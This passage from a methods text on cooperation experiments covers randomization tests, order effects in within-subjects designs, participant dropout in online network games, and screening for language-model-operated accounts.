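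Reshuffling everyone's number of free-riding partners could give each of the three free riders exactly one. No assignment of people to groups can do this, because free riders with exactly one free-riding partner come in pairs within a group, so their number must be even. The test would then compare the data with experiments that could not have happened.

People with two free-riding partners pose another difficulty, because the hypothesis that one such partner has the same effect as none implies nothing about how these people would behave with fewer. Basse and colleagues therefore restrict the test to people with no free-riding partners or one, and in suitable designs shuffle the number of free-riding partners separately among free riders and among everyone else. The resulting p-values are exact even in small experiments. The method assumes that only the types of a person's partners matter,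 not which individuals they are.

### Treatments between people or within one person

Each person faces one treatment in a between-subjects design and several in a within-subjects design. Comparing people with themselves removes lasting differences between people from the comparison. If people's behaviour under two treatments has a correlation of 0.6, 20 people who play both provide as precise a comparison as 100 people divided equally between the treatments. When members of a network interact, the same arithmetic applies to whole networks instead of individuals.

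The disadvantage is that the first treatment may affect behaviour in the second, as it may have done in the Madrid lattice experiment. Researchers often have half the groups play in each order, but this removes the problem only if the effect of going first is the same for both treatments. Suppose cooperation rates are as follows:

| Order | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, then reshuffled | 60% | 40% |
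| Reshuffled, then fixed | 30% | 60% |

In the first phases, fixed and reshuffled networks differ by 30 percentage points. Averaged over both orders, the difference is only 25 points (60% for fixed networks and 35% for reshuffled ones), because cooperative habits carried over in one direction but not the other. Dal Bó and Fréchette avoided this problem in their survey by using only the data from before the first change of treatment.

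### Interactive experiments online

When people play together over the internet, one person's absence or delay affects everyone connected to them. Suppose each participant has a 5% chance of leaving before the end, independently of the others:

| People who must all stay | Chance that at least one leaves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 20 | 64% |

The same calculation applies to waiting. If each person is slow in 5% of rounds, a network of 20 will wait for somebody in 64% of them. Waiting can cause more people to leave. A time limit keeps the game moving, but the experimenter must decide what happens when a player misses it and should tell everyone the rule in advance.

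When a player leaves, the experimenter can end the game for the whole group, let the others continue, or replace the player with a computer. Ending the game loses everyone's later choices. Continuing leaves each of the missing player's neighbours with one fewer connection, which may change how much they earn from cooperating. A computer keeps the network intact, but the experimenter must tell the remaining players about it to avoid deceiving them. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* keeps every decision that people made before they left.

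That preserves data but does not make departures random. If people whose neighbours defect are more likely to quit, the remaining players will look more cooperative than the original group. Researchers can compare how many people leave each treatment and how those people played before leaving. Assigning treatments after everyone has arrived also helps, because otherwise a treatment that needs 20 people may keep only those willing to wait for a large group to fill.

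When players don't have to respond to each other live, a player who drops out removes only their own data. For example, the 32 people who dropped out of Gächter, Lee and Sefton's online strategy-method experiment could not interrupt anyone else's game.

Researchers also need to know that each participant is a person. A quiz about the payoffs can't establish this, because a language model can answer it, and someone who passes can still let a model make the later choices. A hidden program spoils one observation in a one-shot game without feedback, but on a network it also affects its neighbours, as the planted computers did in Suri and Watts's experiment. If 5% of accounts were programs, 64% of networks of 20 would contain at least one. Deleting a suspicious account afterwards would not remove its influence on the others, so researchers should check whether the results hold when they exclude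 every network that contained one.
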